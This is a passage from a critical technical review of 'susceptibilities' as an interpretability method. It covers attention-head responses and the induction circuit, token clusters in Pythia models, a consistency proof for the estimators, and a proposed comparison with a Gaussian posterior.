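This agreement across seeds matters because the components explain so little variance that sampling error is a serious concern. For token responses, Baker and colleagues used four chains with 100 draws each. They checked the components' stability by selecting ten different sets of tokens, but that doesn't test for errors in the weight samples, which affect all the tokens. The additional seeds required new weight samples as well as new models, so they are a stronger check.

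Earlier work had linked three of the five heads with positive weights on the third component to closing brackets, but Baker and colleagues describe this match as less clear than the one for the induction circuit. Another analysis used responses to whole datasets throughout training instead of responses to individual tokens at the end of training. Its first three components explained 85.8, 10.8 and 1.6 per cent of the variance, and they again separated the induction heads from the other heads in the second layer.

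A head's response to a token can also depend on context. For one head, the token "to" in scientific papers had positive susceptibility when it was an English word and negative when it was part of a LaTeX command.

Baker and colleagues also removed heads by setting their outputs to zero and recorded the rise in loss on each token. These rises were almost uncorrelated with the susceptibilities, so a head's susceptibilities cannot be used to predict how much the loss would rise without it.

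Training experiments also provide some evidence. Elliott and Murfet describe one by George Wang and Daniel Murfet that used the second component to weight each token during training. Tokens with scores below a cut-off received a weight between 0 and 4, depending on the experimental condition, and tokens with high scores kept a weight of 1. Such experiments generally achieved the intended changes "qualitatively" when the changes to the data were moderate. This supports using the component as a guide to which data affect the circuit, although a Gaussian that ranked tokens similarly could have suggested much the same intervention.

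The method needs separate samples for every component, so its cost grows with the number of heads. Baker and colleagues report a cost of about $5,000 to measure all 384 heads of a 1.4-billion-parameter model at a single point in training, and about $2,000 for a 410-million-parameter model.

### Clusters of tokens

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-14M. They sampled 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile, and recorded each token's responses across the attention heads as a vector. Their algorithm connects each vector to its nearest neighbours and searches for groups of vectors with many connections to each other and few to the rest.

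It found 510 clusters that the researchers could interpret. One contains the words "True" and "False", another contains the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, and others contain opening brackets after function names. The same symbol can appear in different clusters depending on its use. For example, asterisks used for multiplication are separate from those used for emphasis in formatted text, and full stops inside numbers are separate from those that end sentences after variables.

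Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Half of the clusters matched a feature. The autoencoders came from a different, larger model, Pythia-70M, so the agreement is more impressive in one respect because it cannot depend on accidents of a single training run. But two methods can also agree because both reflect obvious patterns in text, and interpreting the match rate requires knowing how often arbitrary groups of tokens would match. The researchers also found that the clusters remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

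Their explanation for the clusters starts from the probability of each next token in each context. These probabilities form a very large matrix, which one can decompose into patterns called modes. A mode might capture, for example, that some contexts favour a capital letter after a full stop and others a new line. If $s_{\alpha\beta}(z)$ measures how far a pair of modes accounts for token $z$ following its context, the vector of responses is

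$$\chi_z=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(z)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi,$$

where $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair of modes and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average zero. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar responses.

The equation relies only on covariance being linear, so it would also hold if the posterior were Gaussian. Meaningful clusters support the idea that heads respond to patterns in the data, but they don't show that sampling was necessary to find them.

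### What the proof of consistency covers

Susceptibilities are defined using the mean loss over the whole population, but researchers estimate them from a finite dataset. Elliott and Murfet (2026) prove in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* that the difference between the estimate and the population value tends to zero in probability as $n\beta\to\infty$ and $\beta\to0$. Choosing $\beta=1/\log n$ satisfies both conditions. The proof doesn't need an invertible Hessian, and it covers functions that contain a delta function, such as the component loss. Under a further condition, the estimator's average error also tends to zero.

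The proof assumes that the weights lie in a bounded region and that the model is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The second assumption excludes ReLU networks, because the ReLU function has a sharp bend at zero.

Comparing tokens or heads requires a small relative error, which the main theorem, as stated, doesn't guarantee. The absolute error tends to zero, but in a regular model so does the component susceptibility, which shrinks as $1/t^2$. An estimate of exactly zero for every token would therefore also have a vanishing absolute error.

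The experiments are also far from the limit. A million examples with $\beta=1/\log n$ would give $n\beta\approx72{,}000$, but Baker and colleagues used $n\beta=30$ and a localising term ten times that size. Elliott and Murfet assume exact posterior samples, so their proof does not cover errors from SGLD. Those errors could be substantial, because Baker and colleagues used plain SGLD, which sometimes gave plausible but inaccurate learning coefficients for attention heads in Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests.

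### The missing comparison with a Gaussian

Neither Baker and colleagues nor Elliott and Murfet, in their introduction to susceptibilities, compare sampled responses of attention heads with those from a Gaussian posterior. We therefore cannot determine from their results whether using a Gaussian would also have revealed the induction circuit.

One could run the comparison by drawing each head's weights from a Gaussian with precision $tH_{CC}+\gamma I$, where $\gamma$ is the localisation strength, and evaluating the real losses at those weights. The unrestricted samples could stay the same. Any change in the responses would then come from the shape of the posterior within the head. Replacing the losses with their quadratic approximations would separately test whether the losses' higher derivatives matter.

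A simpler control would ignore the curvature and add independent noise with variance $1/\gamma$ to the head's weights. With the published settings, the localising term outweighs the data in every direction where the mean loss has curvature below 10, so this noise might closely resemble the SGLD samples. If the noise also separated the induction heads, the result would depend on how the losses respond to random changes in a head, and hardly at all on the posterior's covariance.
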